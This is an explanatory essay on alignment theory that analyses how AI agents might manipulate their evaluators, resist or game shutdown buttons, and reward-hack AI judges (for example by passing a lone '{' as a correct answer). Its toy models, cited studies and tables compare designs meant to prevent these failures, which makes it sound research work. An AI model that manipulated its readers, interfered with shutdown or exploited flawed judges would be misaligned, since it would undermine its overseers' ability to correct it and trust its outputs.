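A later comment on Armstrong's note describes a way to exploit a fixed probability. Suppose the agent must treat the chance of a press as 50%, whatever it does. Ordinary work is worth 10 if nobody presses the button and 0 if somebody does, so it has an expected value of 5. The agent could instead buy a lottery ticket with a one-in-a-million chance of a prize worth 1,000, and arrange for the button to be pressed if the ticket loses. (These numbers are invented.)

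If the button stays up, the ticket must have won. An agent that conditions on each state of the button therefore values the plan at 0.5 × 1,000 = 500 and buys the ticket. But the ticket will almost certainly lose, and the button will go down. The agent has made an unlikely event look likely by tying it to the button's state, whose probability the agent must hold fixed. The commenter calls such schemes "infinite improbability drives". A report-writing agent could do something similar by arranging to manipulate its reader unless some unlikely event happened.

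The trick fails if the agent evaluates the plan under an intervention, supposing that something outside forces the button to stay up. The ticket still has a one-in-a-million chance of winning, so the plan is worth only 0.5 × 0.001 = 0.0005, and the agent does its ordinary work.

Taylor considered a way to build such an intervention into the world, known as causal-counterfactual indifference. A hidden mechanism has a tiny chance of blocking the button, so that pressing it does nothing, and an equally tiny chance of pressing the button itself. The rest of the time, the button works normally. The designers score the AI only in the two rare cases. They count paperclips if the mechanism blocked the button and reward shutting down if the mechanism pressed it.

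In both cases, pushing the button or guarding it makes no difference, so the AI has no reason to do either. The weights on the two scores work like q₀. Equal weights fix the imputed chance of a press at 50%. If the designers instead matched the weights to how often people would really press the button, the weights would depend on the AI's policy, and self-prediction would return.

Taylor found two problems with the design. The first is that the AI makes bad bets. It optimizes only for cases where the hidden mechanism controls the button, so it acts as if a press had nothing to do with what people want. With equal weights, it treats a press as 50% likely even while an engineer is reaching for the button. If somebody then offered it a bet that gains 11 points if the button stays up and loses 10 if it goes down, the AI would accept and almost always lose.

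The second problem is worse. In some of the cases the AI cares about, people have pushed the button and nothing has happened. They may then try to stop the AI by other means, such as bombs, which would leave it with fewer paperclips. So although the design removes the AI's reason to interfere with the button, it gives the AI a reason to prevent people from resisting, perhaps by manipulating them. The designers could tell people not to resist if the button fails, but that would be a fragile safeguard.

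Taylor attributed both problems to the AI ignoring nearly all of the real probability, which gives it strange beliefs about how the button relates to human intentions. An agent that treats its evaluator's state as fixed could go wrong in the same way. If it assumes that its reader is content, it may plan badly for a discontented reader who complains to the developers.

### Influence without an incentive

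An agent with no incentive to change its evaluator may still change it as a side effect. Everitt and colleagues state that their definition of a control incentive leaves out side effects, so a variable with no effect on the score doesn't count even if every optimal policy pushes it in the same direction. A designer can use the definition to identify what the agent would use as a means, but not to predict what it will leave untouched. Holtman, commenting on Armstrong and Gorman's post, prefers to say that such designs "suppress" an incentive, partly because "remove" suggests too much.

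In their second experiment, for example, Farquhar and colleagues adapted a simulated recommender from Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, with ten types of user and ten types of article. A population of small neural networks learned to predict what each user would click on. Users who clicked visited more often, and all users became more interested in whatever topic they saw. Every ten steps, copies of the best networks replaced the worst. This copying rewards a network for making its users more predictable, because predictable users raise its later scores.

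Farquhar and colleagues treated the users' preferences as delicate and their loyalty as robust, on the view that a service may fairly win loyal users by serving them well. They then changed the score that decides which networks to copy, using each of their three baselines:

- The fixed-state version scored the networks as if users still had their initial preferences.
- The policy baseline used the preferences that users would have developed if they had seen random articles.
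- The state baseline assumed that each user's favourite topic became slightly more of a favourite at every step.

The simulation ran for 2,000 steps with 100 random seeds. All three baselines slowed the drift in preferences by a similar amount, with the policy baseline doing slightly better. Accuracy stayed about the same, loyalty changed as fast as before, and training took less than 15% longer. These are good results for a method that removes a source of reward for the recommender.

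But preferences kept drifting under every baseline. Some of this drift happens even with random recommendations, and the rest happens because an accurate recommender keeps showing users the same favourite topics. Krueger and colleagues' own remedy, for example, moves the networks between groups of users. This reduced drift at first by slowing learning, but later increased it by making the networks more accurate.

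Whether this matters depends on the stability condition, which is that unintended side effects are unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues compare this condition to the difference between safety and security in computing. Making a user type "Delete my repo" before deleting a project prevents accidents, but it won't stop an intruder. With a fixed baseline, the agent might still do harm by accident but no longer tries to, so the baseline helps most with things that are easy to break on purpose but hard to break by accident.

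They suggest that political beliefs may be like this, because many influences already push people in different directions. That seems plausible for a single article, but less so for a system that chooses most of what a person reads. Their simulation can't settle the question, because it assumes every exposure shifts preferences.

### Effects that the agent can't separate

To use a fixed baseline, an agent has to predict how an evaluator in the baseline state would respond to each action. This can be impossible to learn from experience. If M always changes the evaluator's state, nobody ever observes an unmanipulated evaluator scoring M, so the agent has to guess u(M,n).

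The result depends on the agent's guess about how a reader with taste n would score M. In the version of the example where a manipulated reader gives M a 10, the true scores with taste fixed at n are 8 for H and 2 for M. But the agent's data contain only honest reports that scored 8 and manipulative reports that scored 10. The simplest model that fits these data is that every reader gives M a 10, and an agent that adopts this model writes M. The baseline removes the incentive in theory, but the agent still manipulates its reader, just as an ordinary maximiser would.

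Armstrong and Gorman describe this problem in a version of their mobile game where the flashy weapon is a mace instead of a sword. The mace is still no better than the longsword, but players use the two weapons differently. Losing to the mace makes the player overrate it, but also teaches the player something about fighting with one. The designers want the agent to ignore the change in the player's ratings but not the change in skill.

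| What the player has learned | Player's rating of the weapons | What the player buys |
|---|---|---|
| How to use a sword | Original, equal | Longsword |
| How to use a mace | Mace overrated | Mace |
| How to use a mace | Original, equal | Never observed |

The agent needs the last row to work out what the mace opponent would earn if the player's ratings stayed the same. Two models fit its data equally well. If purchases depend on ratings, this player would buy the longsword, and the baseline works as the designers hoped. If purchases depend on skill, the player would buy the mace, and the agent picks the mace opponent. Skill then stands in for the overrating that the agent is supposed to ignore.

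More data may help, but Armstrong and Gorman warn that the missing combination will come from unusual people. For example, the only player who learns to use a mace without overrating it might be an artist who doesn't notice how powerful the weapons are and buys the mace for its looks. The agent would then base its plans for every player on this one.

Holtman replies that the designers could treat skill like ratings and predict purchases from the player's original skill too. This closes the gap, but the agent then ignores another legitimate effect of its choice. If the designers keep doing this, the agent has less and less to optimise, and Holtman notes that they might as well pick opponents at random.

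Farquhar and colleagues reached a related conclusion from theory. When an agent acts over several steps, experiments alone can't identify the path-specific effect, because parts of the robust state affect the score both directly and through the delicate state. Designers can compute the effect in a simulation or approximate it under further assumptions. This is easy for a simulated recommender, but for a real user it requires a model of how that person would have responded with different opinions, which is most of what the designers didn't know.

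Everitt and colleagues suggest collecting cleaner data by showing each post individually, so that earlier posts haven't influenced the user. Holtman thinks this could work, but points out that it would leave very little training data for each user, so recommendations might get much worse. Recommenders usually pool clicks from many people, which makes it harder to tell original opinions from influenced ones. Showing posts one at a time also wouldn't help with a report that changes its reader before the reader scores it. The designers would need someone to judge the report without being affected by it.

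### Can an indifferent adviser explain anything?

Some agents are useful only because they influence people. In *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023) tested path-specific objectives in two small games, only one of which has an agent of this kind.

In the first, a player is strong 90% of the time and weak 10% of the time, and an opponent wants to attack only a weak player. The player can defend or retreat, and the opponent sees which. The player gets 2 points for avoiding an attack and 1 point for defending when strong or retreating when weak. Ordinary training produces a player that always defends, because a weak player avoids the attack by bluffing. When the researchers removed the player's influence on the opponent's decision during training, the player could affect only the 1 point for matching its action to its strength, so it learned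 to retreat when weak.

In the second game, a sender knows a number and a receiver bets on it after seeing the sender's message. The sender scores when the receiver bets correctly, but 10% of the time it can score more by misleading the receiver. With its influence on the receiver removed, every message had the same value to the sender, so it learned nothing and neither deceived nor informed the receiver. Another method, which tested each new policy for deception before adopting it, found the best honest policy in both games. That test checked every possible situation, which may not be practical outside games this small.

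Byrnes (2026), in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, makes a similar objection about advanced AI. An AI might avoid manipulation by giving people relevant information without caring what they end up wanting. Byrnes thinks this fits our intuitions about manipulation well, but he expects the most important use of such an AI to be discovering surprising truths and explaining them. To explain something difficult, the AI has to notice where its listeners are confused and look for a better way to put it. It is then trying to change their beliefs, and changing people's beliefs often changes what they want.

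As an invented example of this drawback, suppose an adviser can give a full explanation, which 90% of people understand, or a quick answer, which 30% understand. People give it 10 points if they understand and nothing if they don't, and the extra effort of a full explanation takes away 2 points. An adviser that counts every effect of its answer expects 0.9 × 10 − 2 = 7 points from the full explanation and 0.3 × 10 = 3 from the quick answer, so it gives the full explanation. An adviser that takes its listener's understanding as given assumes the same chance of being understood either way, so it always rates the quick answer 2 points higher.

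Two replies to Byrnes's post try to save part of the idea. One commenter would let an AI influence beliefs only in permitted ways, which would often mean disregarding long-term effects. For example, if someone asked the AI about the document that sets out how AI models should behave, the AI could help them understand the relevant considerations, but it shouldn't choose its words for their effect on the final document. The commenter accepts that this would make some advice worse, but thinks answering people's questions would still do a lot of good.

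Another commenter suggests that the AI should aim for people to understand the evidence and arguments fully, without aiming for any particular conclusion. If people understood an argument and still rejected it because of some bias, the AI wouldn't try to get around the bias.

In the language of path-specific objectives, this second reply treats understanding as robust and the conclusion as delicate. It solves the problem in the invented example, because the adviser can again count the 60-point difference in how many people understand. As in the case of the mace, the agent must separate two things that usually change together, in this case understanding an argument and accepting its conclusion. But here it is easy to find one without the other, because many people understand an argument and reject it, and an agent could learn how they respond.

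The adviser may also be wrong. Another commenter points out that a sincere believer in a conspiracy theory wants people to understand too. An adviser that cares about people's understanding won't push an agenda on them, but it can still mislead them if it is confidently mistaken.

### Doing nothing as the baseline

Designers sometimes go further and penalise an AI for changing people at all. Byrnes discusses a proposal by the alignment researcher Max Harms that compares a person's values with what they would have been if the AI had done nothing. Harms's formula multiplies measures of how much power the AI gives the person and how similar the two sets of values are, so any change in values lowers the score.

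This differs from a path-specific objective, which neither rewards nor penalizes the agent for changing the delicate state. An agent with a path-specific objective might discuss philosophy with someone who asks and not care what they conclude, while an agent with Harms's formula would have a reason to avoid the subject. Harms admits that the rule discourages changes people would welcome on reflection, even ones that come from something as harmless as talking about the history of philosophy. Harms calls it a bad choice, but doesn't know of a better formula.

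Byrnes thought Harms understated the problem, because even a plain fact can change what a person wants. Harms replied that the formula concerns what people value for its own sake, not their plans. An AI could tell someone that a shop is closed, which would change their plan to go there, but it shouldn't change how much they care about pigs by telling them intense stories about pigs suffering. Byrnes accepted that the original criticism might be overstated, but had no good idea how to give an AI a goal that depends on such an abstract distinction.

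The pig example also shows how much the distinction leaves out. Many people would want to know how pigs suffer and would see the resulting change in their values as an improvement.

A do-nothing baseline can also prevent an AI from protecting people. If someone else would manipulate a person if the AI did nothing, the baseline includes the manipulated values, and the AI loses points for defending the person. Harms agrees that this is a flaw and that, in the extreme, the AI might manipulate the person itself to match the baseline. One possible fix is to compare the AI's action with doing nothing for only a moment, so that the baseline stays close to what the person values now.

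Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of scoring an AI whose users' preferences can change, including scoring it by users' initial preferences and by how those preferences would have changed without the AI. Each method either allowed influence that seems undesirable or was so restrictive that, in many settings, the AI's best option was to do nothing.

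## What other designs remove the bad equilibrium, and at what price?

A fixed baseline prevents self-fulfilling manipulation by excluding the agent's own behaviour from its estimate of the evaluator, but the estimate may then be false. Designers who want the estimate to reflect the agent's behaviour can instead make the evaluator harder to influence, penalise the agent for influencing it, lower the agent's initial expectation that it will manipulate, or have the agent choose between whole policies.

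A remedy should work in both versions of the report-writing example, because a designer who hasn't manipulated anyone can't tell which one applies. In both versions, an unmanipulated reader gives the honest report (H) a score of 8 and the manipulative one (M) a 2. A manipulated reader gives H a 3 and gives M a 7 in the first version or a 10 in the second. In the first version, the given-state agent chooses M if it thinks the reader is more than 60% likely to be manipulated. In the second, the threshold is about 46%.

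### Evaluators that are harder to influence

If M's chance of changing the reader, s, is below these thresholds, honesty is the only equilibrium. Smaller reductions in s also help, because the agent prefers M only if it thinks its probability of manipulating is above 0.6/s. If M works 75% of the time, that probability must be above 80%.

A given-state agent can need a more resistant evaluator to stay honest than an ordinary maximiser does. When a manipulated reader gives M a 10, an ordinary maximiser expects 2 + 8s from M, which beats 8 only if s is above 75%. If s is between 46% and 75%, the ordinary maximiser is honest but the given-state agent can still settle on M.

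Other people's influence reduces the margin. If others have already manipulated a share b of readers, M raises that share to b + (1 − b)s. If b is 30%, s must be below 43% in the first version and below 23% in the second. Once b passes the threshold, only M is left, however resistant the remaining readers are.

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) tested a way to make people more resistant to manipulation. In the experiment, 488 people asked for advice from an AI that was pursuing a harmful hidden objective. For some of them, the interface labelled manipulative tactics, such as flattery, and explained the possible incentives behind them. These participants' beliefs moved 78% less towards the AI's objective. If M worked on 90% of readers and warnings reduced that by the same proportion, s would be about 20%, which is low enough in both versions. But the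 experiment measured how far beliefs moved on average, whereas s is the share of readers whose ranking of the reports reverses.

Warnings also have drawbacks. In an earlier trial, the 12 participants rarely used a panel that listed every tactic, and they said the amount of information was overwhelming. In the main experiment, people who saw warnings considered the AI less reliable and less ethical. That was reasonable, since every participant was talking to a manipulative AI, but we can't tell from this how the warnings would affect people's ratings of honest advice.

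Warnings could fail if they also made readers suspicious of honest reports. Suppose they lower s to 55% but lead unmanipulated readers to give H a 6 instead of an 8. Honesty's lead with those readers falls from 6 points to 4, which lowers the threshold in the first version from 60% to 50%. Because s is still above the threshold, M still confirms itself.

AI judges, which grade the work of other AI systems, have a similar problem. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) reports that rewriting an agent's stated reasoning to manipulate judges raised their false positive rates by 20 to 30 percentage points. Better prompts and scoring rubrics reduced the effect but didn't eliminate it, and the stricter judges also missed more genuine successes.

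A judge's overall accuracy is a poor guide to how easy it is to exploit. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained a small language model on maths problems with an AI judge as its only source of reward. One judge was 97.9% accurate on a standard test but accepted a lone "{" as a correct answer to 63% of problems. The model that judge was built from was 93.3% accurate and accepted "{" for 13%. On hard problems, the trained model learned to exploit the more accurate judge in all three runs and the less accurate one in only one run. It never exploited a judge that accepted each worthless answer, such as "{", on at most 0.4% of problems. The judges did not change during training, so the results apply to s only by analogy.

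Changes to training may partly make up for a weak judge. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) studies a penalty on the size of the gradient, the slope that training follows. Training with a weaker judge and this penalty led to the same performance as training with a stronger judge and no penalty. But according to the paper, the penalty could even cause exploitation with some kinds of faulty reward.

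A designer who relies on a low s has to keep measuring it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an estimate that persuasiveness rises by about 1.8 percentage points for each tenfold increase in training compute. If s rose at that rate, going from 50% to 60% would take more than five tenfold increases. But the report adds that training models on whether they convinced the user makes them more persuasive still, and that AI agents could research a target or offer gifts. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports experiments on policy, finance and health in three countries. It measures manipulation's effect on people separately from how often a model attempts it, and these measures correspond roughly to s and p.

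### Charging for influence

Suppose the designer subtracts 5 points whenever the reader ends up manipulated. An ordinary maximiser would lose those points by choosing M. A given-state agent treats the reader's state as fixed, so it expects to lose the same amount whichever report it writes, and the penalty doesn't affect its choice. The penalty must therefore depend on how much each report would change the reader, and the agent must count that penalty while still ignoring the benefits of the change.

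To remove the bad equilibrium, the charge must also exceed M's lead with a manipulated reader, which is 4 points in the first version and 7 in the second. An ordinary maximiser would need no charge in the first version and a charge of just over 2 points in the second.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, developed a penalty for recommenders. They trained a model on past recommendations and clicks to predict how users' preferences would change under a new recommender. They then rewarded the recommender for content that users would like by three standards: the preferences they actually developed, their initial preferences, and the preferences they would have developed from random recommendations. The table gives average total engagement for simulated users:

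| Recommender | By the preferences users developed | By initial preferences | By preferences after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| With the penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The penalty reduced ordinary engagement by about 30%, but the recommender did much better by the other two standards. Those figures come from training directly on the simulated users, and training on the learned model of those users gave similar results. The method still relies on an assumption about how preferences lead to clicks, and nobody can check a real user's preferences the way the researchers checked the simulated ones.

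We can apply the same idea to the report-writing agent by adding to its objective w times the score an unmanipulated reader would give. An agent that is certain it will choose M then values H at 3 + 8w and M at 7 + 2w, so it switches to H if w is above 2/3. In the second version, w has to be above 7/6. The recommender's objective has two such terms, each with a weight of 1. If random content leaves readers unmanipulated, the two terms together give w = 2, which is enough in both versions. Like a fixed baseline, though, this design requires knowing how an unmanipulated reader would score M.

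### What the designer has to detect

A change in someone's judgement can be hard to see in their behaviour. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) study a user who repeatedly chooses between options and learns from the results. Suppose an option works 80% of the time but the user notices only half of its successes. This user makes choices with the same probabilities as an unbiased user whose option works 40% of the time, so someone who sees only the choices can't tell the two users apart.

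An observer can sometimes detect a user's bias by interfering. For example, a user with a confirmation bias dismisses failures of an option they already believe in. To test for this, the observer can make that option fail many times in a row. An unbiased user will give up on it, while a strongly biased user will keep choosing it. But this test wouldn't identify the user who misses half the successes, because that user sees every failure. It also requires deliberately giving people bad results.

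Even a visible change may have a cause other than the agent. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) found that rewording the question changed which option people said they preferred. A designer who only compared readers before and after a report could penalize the agent for the effects of a new questionnaire.

The designer might instead ask the agent how much it expects to influence the reader. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove that no training method based only on an agent's behaviour can guarantee that it will report its beliefs honestly, even if all the feedback in training is correct. The agent may learn to give whatever answer its evaluator would judge true. During training this looks the same as honesty, but the answers can differ when the evaluator is wrong. That can happen here, because a manipulated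 reader may sincerely deny having been manipulated. Such training might still work often, and the theorem doesn't cover methods that examine the agent's internal workings.

Ignoring influence doesn't avoid these problems. In a later paper, Carroll and colleagues compare ignoring it to "fairness through unawareness", the attempt to make an algorithm fair by leaving out attributes such as sex. They argue that designers need to model changes in people's preferences explicitly.

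### When good reports also change people

Honest reports change readers too, often by explaining something. Suppose H changes a reader's views half as much as M does, and the designer, who can't tell the two kinds of change apart, charges k points for a change as large as M's. The agent can also write a bland report that changes nobody, which gets 6 from an unmanipulated reader and 1 from a manipulated one. In the first version, the stable choices are:

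| Charge k | Stable choices |
|---|---|
| Below 4 | Honest report, manipulative report |
| Between 4 and 6 | Bland report, manipulative report |
| Above 6 | Bland report |

No level of the charge makes the honest report the only stable choice, because the bland report becomes better than the honest one before the charge is high enough to remove M. In the second version, the charge has to exceed 9 to remove M, so the agent has even more reason to give the bland report.

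To avoid this, the designer has to separate good influence from bad. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) counts a revision as manipulation if it shifts the AI reviewer's judgement without a corresponding improvement in the scientific evidence. But a revised discussion section could raise the score by explaining a limitation more clearly, or just by leading the reviewer to give the same weakness less weight. Telling which happened requires a measure of quality that the revision can't influence, and a designer who had one could use it to score the agent instead.

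A designer could avoid setting a price by offering option X, the same report without the persuasion. This works only if a manipulated reader would score X higher than M.

### Starting the agent off honest

Another remedy is to make the agent expect from the start that it will be honest. An agent that begins with a 10% chance of choosing M settles on honesty in both versions, so the designer doesn't need to know how a manipulated reader would score M. This may also require only a fairly small change to training, with little loss of ability. Tice and colleagues added documents about well-behaved AI systems to a model's training text, and got most of the benefit by adding them only in the last 10% of its basic training. Average performance on seven tests of ability fell by at most 4 percentage points.

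The bad equilibrium still exists, though, and a shock can push the agent into it. Suppose an agent that predicts a 10% chance that it will manipulate reads a false report that its copies often manipulate people, and raises its prediction to 50%. It then returns to honesty in the first version but goes on to manipulate in the second.

A shock can also move the boundary. If others have manipulated a share b of readers and M always works on the rest, the boundary in the first version is (0.6 − b)/(1 − b). When b is 30%, the boundary is 43%, so an agent with a self-prediction of 25% will be honest. If a rival's campaign then raises b to 50%, the boundary falls to 20%, and the same agent ends up manipulating though it has learned nothing new about itself. An agent that has already deliberated its way to near-certain honesty is safer, because it would take a larger shock to push the boundary below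 its self-prediction.

The experiments by Lyu and colleagues suggest that whether a model learns to exploit its judge depends partly on its starting habits, which a small amount of training data can change. Only 19 of 174,760 answers from the original model were worthless answers of the 14 kinds they studied, and control runs from that model showed no exploitation in 300 training steps. The researchers then added two kinds of worthless answer to the model's earlier training examples, making up 3% to 3.8% of them. After this change, the model exploited the judge in all six runs.

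In each of those runs, the model first exploited the kind of answer with the higher product of two numbers: how often the model produced it and how often the judge accepted it. The chance of a manipulated reader in the report-writing example is also a product, p × s, so a designer can lower it by changing the agent, the evaluator or both. But a low starting probability gives weaker protection against a judge with a fixed flaw than it does in the report-writing example, where a p that starts below the threshold falls further. The flawed judge rewards the worthless answer whatever the model predicts about its own behavior, so the model may still learn to exploit the flaw later.

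Patching individual flaws also has limits. Lyu and colleagues repeated four runs with a rule that made the judge reject one kind of worthless answer, and in each repeat the model exploited another kind.

### Choosing whole policies

An agent that compares whole policies, including their effects on the reader, makes the same choices as one that picks the highest-scoring equilibrium. Both agents are honest in the first version and manipulate in the second.

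*Performative Prediction* divides the gain from a new policy into learning, which means doing better under current conditions, and steering, which means changing the conditions. Switching from H to M with the current reader lowers the score from 8 to 2, so the gain from learning is −6. Changing the reader then raises M's score to 7 in the first version and 10 in the second, so the gain from steering is +5 or +8. The total is −1 in the first version and +2 in the second.

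So the agent manipulates in the second version because it counts the gain from steering, which the given-state rule was meant to exclude. *Performative Power* (2022) describes the same incentive for firms. A firm that optimises for results after deployment can do better than one that only learns from past data, because it can steer people towards more predictable behaviour.

The agent also has to compare policies that are very different from each other. Suppose the reader's taste depends on the share p of past reports that were M. The average score in the first version is then

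W(p) = (1 − p)(8 − 5p) + p(2 + 5p) = 8 − 11p + 10p²

A system that always writes M gets 7. If it writes M only 90% of the time, its average falls to 6.2, so a learner that makes small changes and keeps the improvements will stay at M. It would have to write M less than 10% of the time to average more than 7.

Chen and Huang's bonus for randomness avoids this problem. If the bonus is large enough, any policy that no small change can improve is the best one. In the report-writing example, such a bonus would keep the agent writing M some of the time.

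### Can a causal agent justify the best policy?

An agent's ex ante optimal policy is the one it would have wanted to commit to before facing the problem. In Newcomb's problem, that policy is to take one box, but causal decision theory (CDT) recommends taking both. In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) ask whether an agent that follows CDT could justify the ex ante optimal policy by changing its beliefs about where it is.

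Suppose the predictor works by simulating the chooser, and the chooser thinks there is a 50% chance that it is the simulation. If it is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the opaque box. If it is the real chooser, taking one box costs it $1,000. So even causal reasoning favors taking one box, by an expected 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500.

We can apply this to a reader who forms a taste by simulating the report-writing agent once. Suppose the agent expects to choose M. If it is the real agent, M beats H by 7 − 3 = 4. If it is the simulation, choosing M produces a manipulated reader, so the real agent's M gets 7 instead of 2, a gain of 5. M is ahead by 4.5 on average, so the agent has even more reason to stay with M than before. In the second version, M is ahead by 7.5. An agent that expects to choose H has a similar reason to stay with H,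 which is ahead by 5.5 in both versions.

Cooper and colleagues' main theorem explains why both choices remain acceptable. With suitable beliefs about where it is, a causal agent can accept a policy exactly when no small shift towards any action would raise the average score. The policy that is best in advance always passes this test, but others can pass too. For W(p), three policies pass: always writing H, always writing M, and writing M 55% of the time, which is the worst policy of all. In the paper's version of the prisoner's dilemma with identical twins, the probabilities of cooperating that pass are 0, about 36% and about 88%. The best possible probability is about 88%, and the worst is about 36%. Cooper and colleagues want beliefs that can justify a good policy, not a method that always selects one.

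Their argument has several requirements:

- The agent must think it might be the prediction, even if the predictor doesn't literally simulate it.
- The predictor's behaviour must change smoothly as the agent's policy changes. (A weaker result, based on a series of approximations, requires only that there are no sudden jumps.)
- Once the policies are set, random choices made at different times must be independent of each other.

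A reader who trusts a writer only if the writer's chance of manipulating is exactly zero would break the second requirement. Cooper and colleagues prove that in at least one problem with a sudden jump, no reasonable beliefs about the agent's location can justify the best policy. Beliefs are reasonable in their sense if the agent gives some probability to being each exact copy of itself that might exist, and none to being in a situation that never occurs.

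Designers might not want the argument to succeed in any case, because the policy that is best in advance can be to manipulate.

### Scoring actions as if the agent had refused a change

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) proposes a design for an AI whose developers may want to shut it down or change its goals. The AI can refuse either without penalty. The design scores each action by how well it would do if the AI refused, whether or not the AI actually refuses, and adds a small bonus for accepting. In the shutdown game, making 10 paperclips scores 10 and destroying the button to make 9 scores 9, so the AI makes 10 and accepts shutdown if someone presses the button. This is better than the given-state agent's equilibrium, in which the agent shuts itself down half the time.

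Hudson proves that the method doesn't reduce performance compared with the original goal until a change arrives, as long as actions have the same effects whichever goal the AI has. One weakness is that the AI has no reason to avoid disrupting the developers' channel if it loses nothing by doing so. In simple grid worlds, the method made agents accept changes. When Hudson described it to language models in a prompt, they were much less likely to disguise their reasoning to avoid shutdown.

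For the report-writing agent, the method would score each report as if the reader had refused to be influenced, which gives 8 for H and 2 for M in both versions. Hudson's AI controls whether it accepts a change to its own goals, but nobody can give a reader the same control over being persuaded. The designer would have to imagine the refusal, which amounts to using a fixed baseline.

The table compares the designs. Percentages give the probability of M in an unstable mixed equilibrium.

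| Design | Equilibria if a manipulated reader gives M 7 | Equilibria if a manipulated reader gives M 10 | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Given-state rule alone | H, M, 60% | H, M, 46% | The agent predicts its own behaviour and its effects accurately |
| Fixed baseline of an unmanipulated reader | H | H | The agent knows how such a reader would score M |
| Hudson's method, applied to the reader | H | H | The agent can predict scores as if the reader had refused to change |
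| Harder evaluator: M works half the time | H | H, M, 92% | Persuasion doesn't become more effective, and few readers are manipulated already |
| Charge of 5 points for M's influence | H | H, M, 85% | The designer can tell M's influence from that of honest reports |
| Same report offered without the persuasion | H | H | A manipulated reader scores it higher than M |
| Starting self-prediction of 10% | H, M, 60% (the agent reaches H) | H, M, 46% (the agent reaches H) | No shock carries the agent across the boundary |
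| Choice of whole policies, or of the highest-scoring equilibrium | H | M | Manipulation never raises the agent's score |

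## What changes when the agent acts over many steps?

An agent that acts only once has to estimate its evaluator's state before it chooses, but one that acts over many steps can watch the evaluator and adjust, so it may later observe what it first had to guess. Its goal may also change, because people correct AI systems while the systems are running. An agent that expects this has to plan for the possibility that it will later have a different goal.

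### The ten-step shutdown game

*Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* extends the four-action shutdown game to ten steps. On each step the AI can make a paperclip, press the shutdown button, destroy the button, or shut itself down for the rest of the game. A human presses the button once the AI has made eight paperclips, unless the AI has destroyed the button. The AI can see whether the button is down. If the button stays up throughout, the AI scores one point per paperclip. If the button goes down, the AI instead scores one point for each step on which it shuts down or is already off.

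The AI takes the button's state as given, and no simple plan is stable. If it expects to make a paperclip on every step, it assumes the button will go down and would rather shut down at once, for 10 points. If it expects to shut down at once, it assumes the button will stay up and would rather make ten paperclips. Destroying the button or pressing it uses a step, so each scores 9 while another plan scores 10.

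Taylor proposed a mixture in which half the time the AI makes seven paperclips and shuts down on step 8, and half the time it makes eight and shuts down on step 9. The button then goes down half the time. With the button up, the AI makes an average of 7.5 paperclips, and with the button down, it spends an average of 2.5 steps shut down, so the computed value is 0.5 × 7.5 + 0.5 × 2.5 = 5.

This solution fails because the AI can look at the button. It could make eight paperclips, check the button, and then shut down if it is down or make two more if it is up. With the same 50% chance of a press, that plan is worth 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 10 = 6.

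A commenter on the post worked out a corrected answer. Let r be the imputed chance that the button goes down after step 8:

| Plan | Score if the button stays up | Score if it goes down | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down at once | 0 | 10 | 10r |
| Make n paperclips (1 to 8), then shut down | n | 10 − n | n + (10 − 2n)r |
| Make nine, but stop if the button goes down | 9 | 2 | 9 − 7r |
| Make ten, but stop if the button goes down | 10 | 2 | 10 − 8r |

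When r is low, the AI prefers the plan to make ten paperclips, but that plan leads to a press, so r should be 1. When r is high, it prefers to shut down at once, in which case r should be 0. The two plans are equally good when 10r = 10 − 8r, which gives r = 5/9. Every other plan is worth less at that r. The AI therefore sets out to make ten paperclips with probability 5/9 and shuts down at once with probability 4/9. The computed value is 50/9, or about 5.6.

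The AI's actual score is much lower. Whenever it sets out to make ten paperclips, the human presses the button after the eighth, and the AI shuts down for the last two steps and scores 2. If it shuts down at once instead, the button stays up and the AI scores 0. The average is 5/9 × 2 = 10/9, or about 1.1. The AI could have scored 7 every time, without touching the button, by making seven paperclips and stopping. But it values that plan at only 43/9, or about 4.8, because it ignores that stopping at seven prevents the press.

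Even the corrected answer assumes that the AI sticks to the plan it picked at the start. If it recalculates after making four paperclips, it knows that it is on its way to ten. It should therefore expect a press, so stopping looks better (worth 6) than carrying on (worth 2). But if it were sure to stop, it should expect no press, and carrying on would look better (10) than stopping (4). The new equilibrium is to carry on 60% of the time. An AI that foresaw this at the start would put the chance of a press at 5/9 × 0.6, or 1/3, and its original mixture would no longer be an equilibrium.

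### Ignoring a warning

In another example from the comments, an AI sees a fair coin land and then makes either a paperclip or a staple. Somebody then presses a button if the coin landed heads, but not if it landed tails. A paperclip is worth α if the button is pressed, a staple is worth β if it isn't, and any other combination is worth nothing. The sensible policy is to make a paperclip after heads and a staple after tails.

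Taylor and Olah's rule doesn't recommend this. It scores a policy by supposing that something outside forces the button up or down, with a 50% chance of each. A forced button has nothing to do with the coin, so the value of a policy is

½ · [α · P(paperclip) + β · P(staple)]

If α is 3 and β is 2, the AI makes a paperclip every time and gets 1.5 on average. Following the coin would actually earn 2.5, but its value under the rule is only 1.25. The rule permits the AI to follow the coin only when α and β are equal.

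One commenter thought the rule was working as intended, because the coin matters only through its effect on the button, and the designers had asked the AI to ignore effects that pass through the button. Another replied that designers would want more. People might visibly reach for the button several steps before pressing it, perhaps because lightning has struck the AI or it has started making too many paperclips. A well-built AI would take this as a sign that something was wrong with its goal and begin to shut down safely, without trying to influence whether the button is pressed.

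The reply seems right, at least for the coin, which the AI can't influence. To ignore its own influence, the agent only has to use the same imputed state for every action it is comparing. That state can still depend on what the agent has already observed, o:

q(e | o) = Σₐ′ p(a′ | o) · P(e | o, do(a′))

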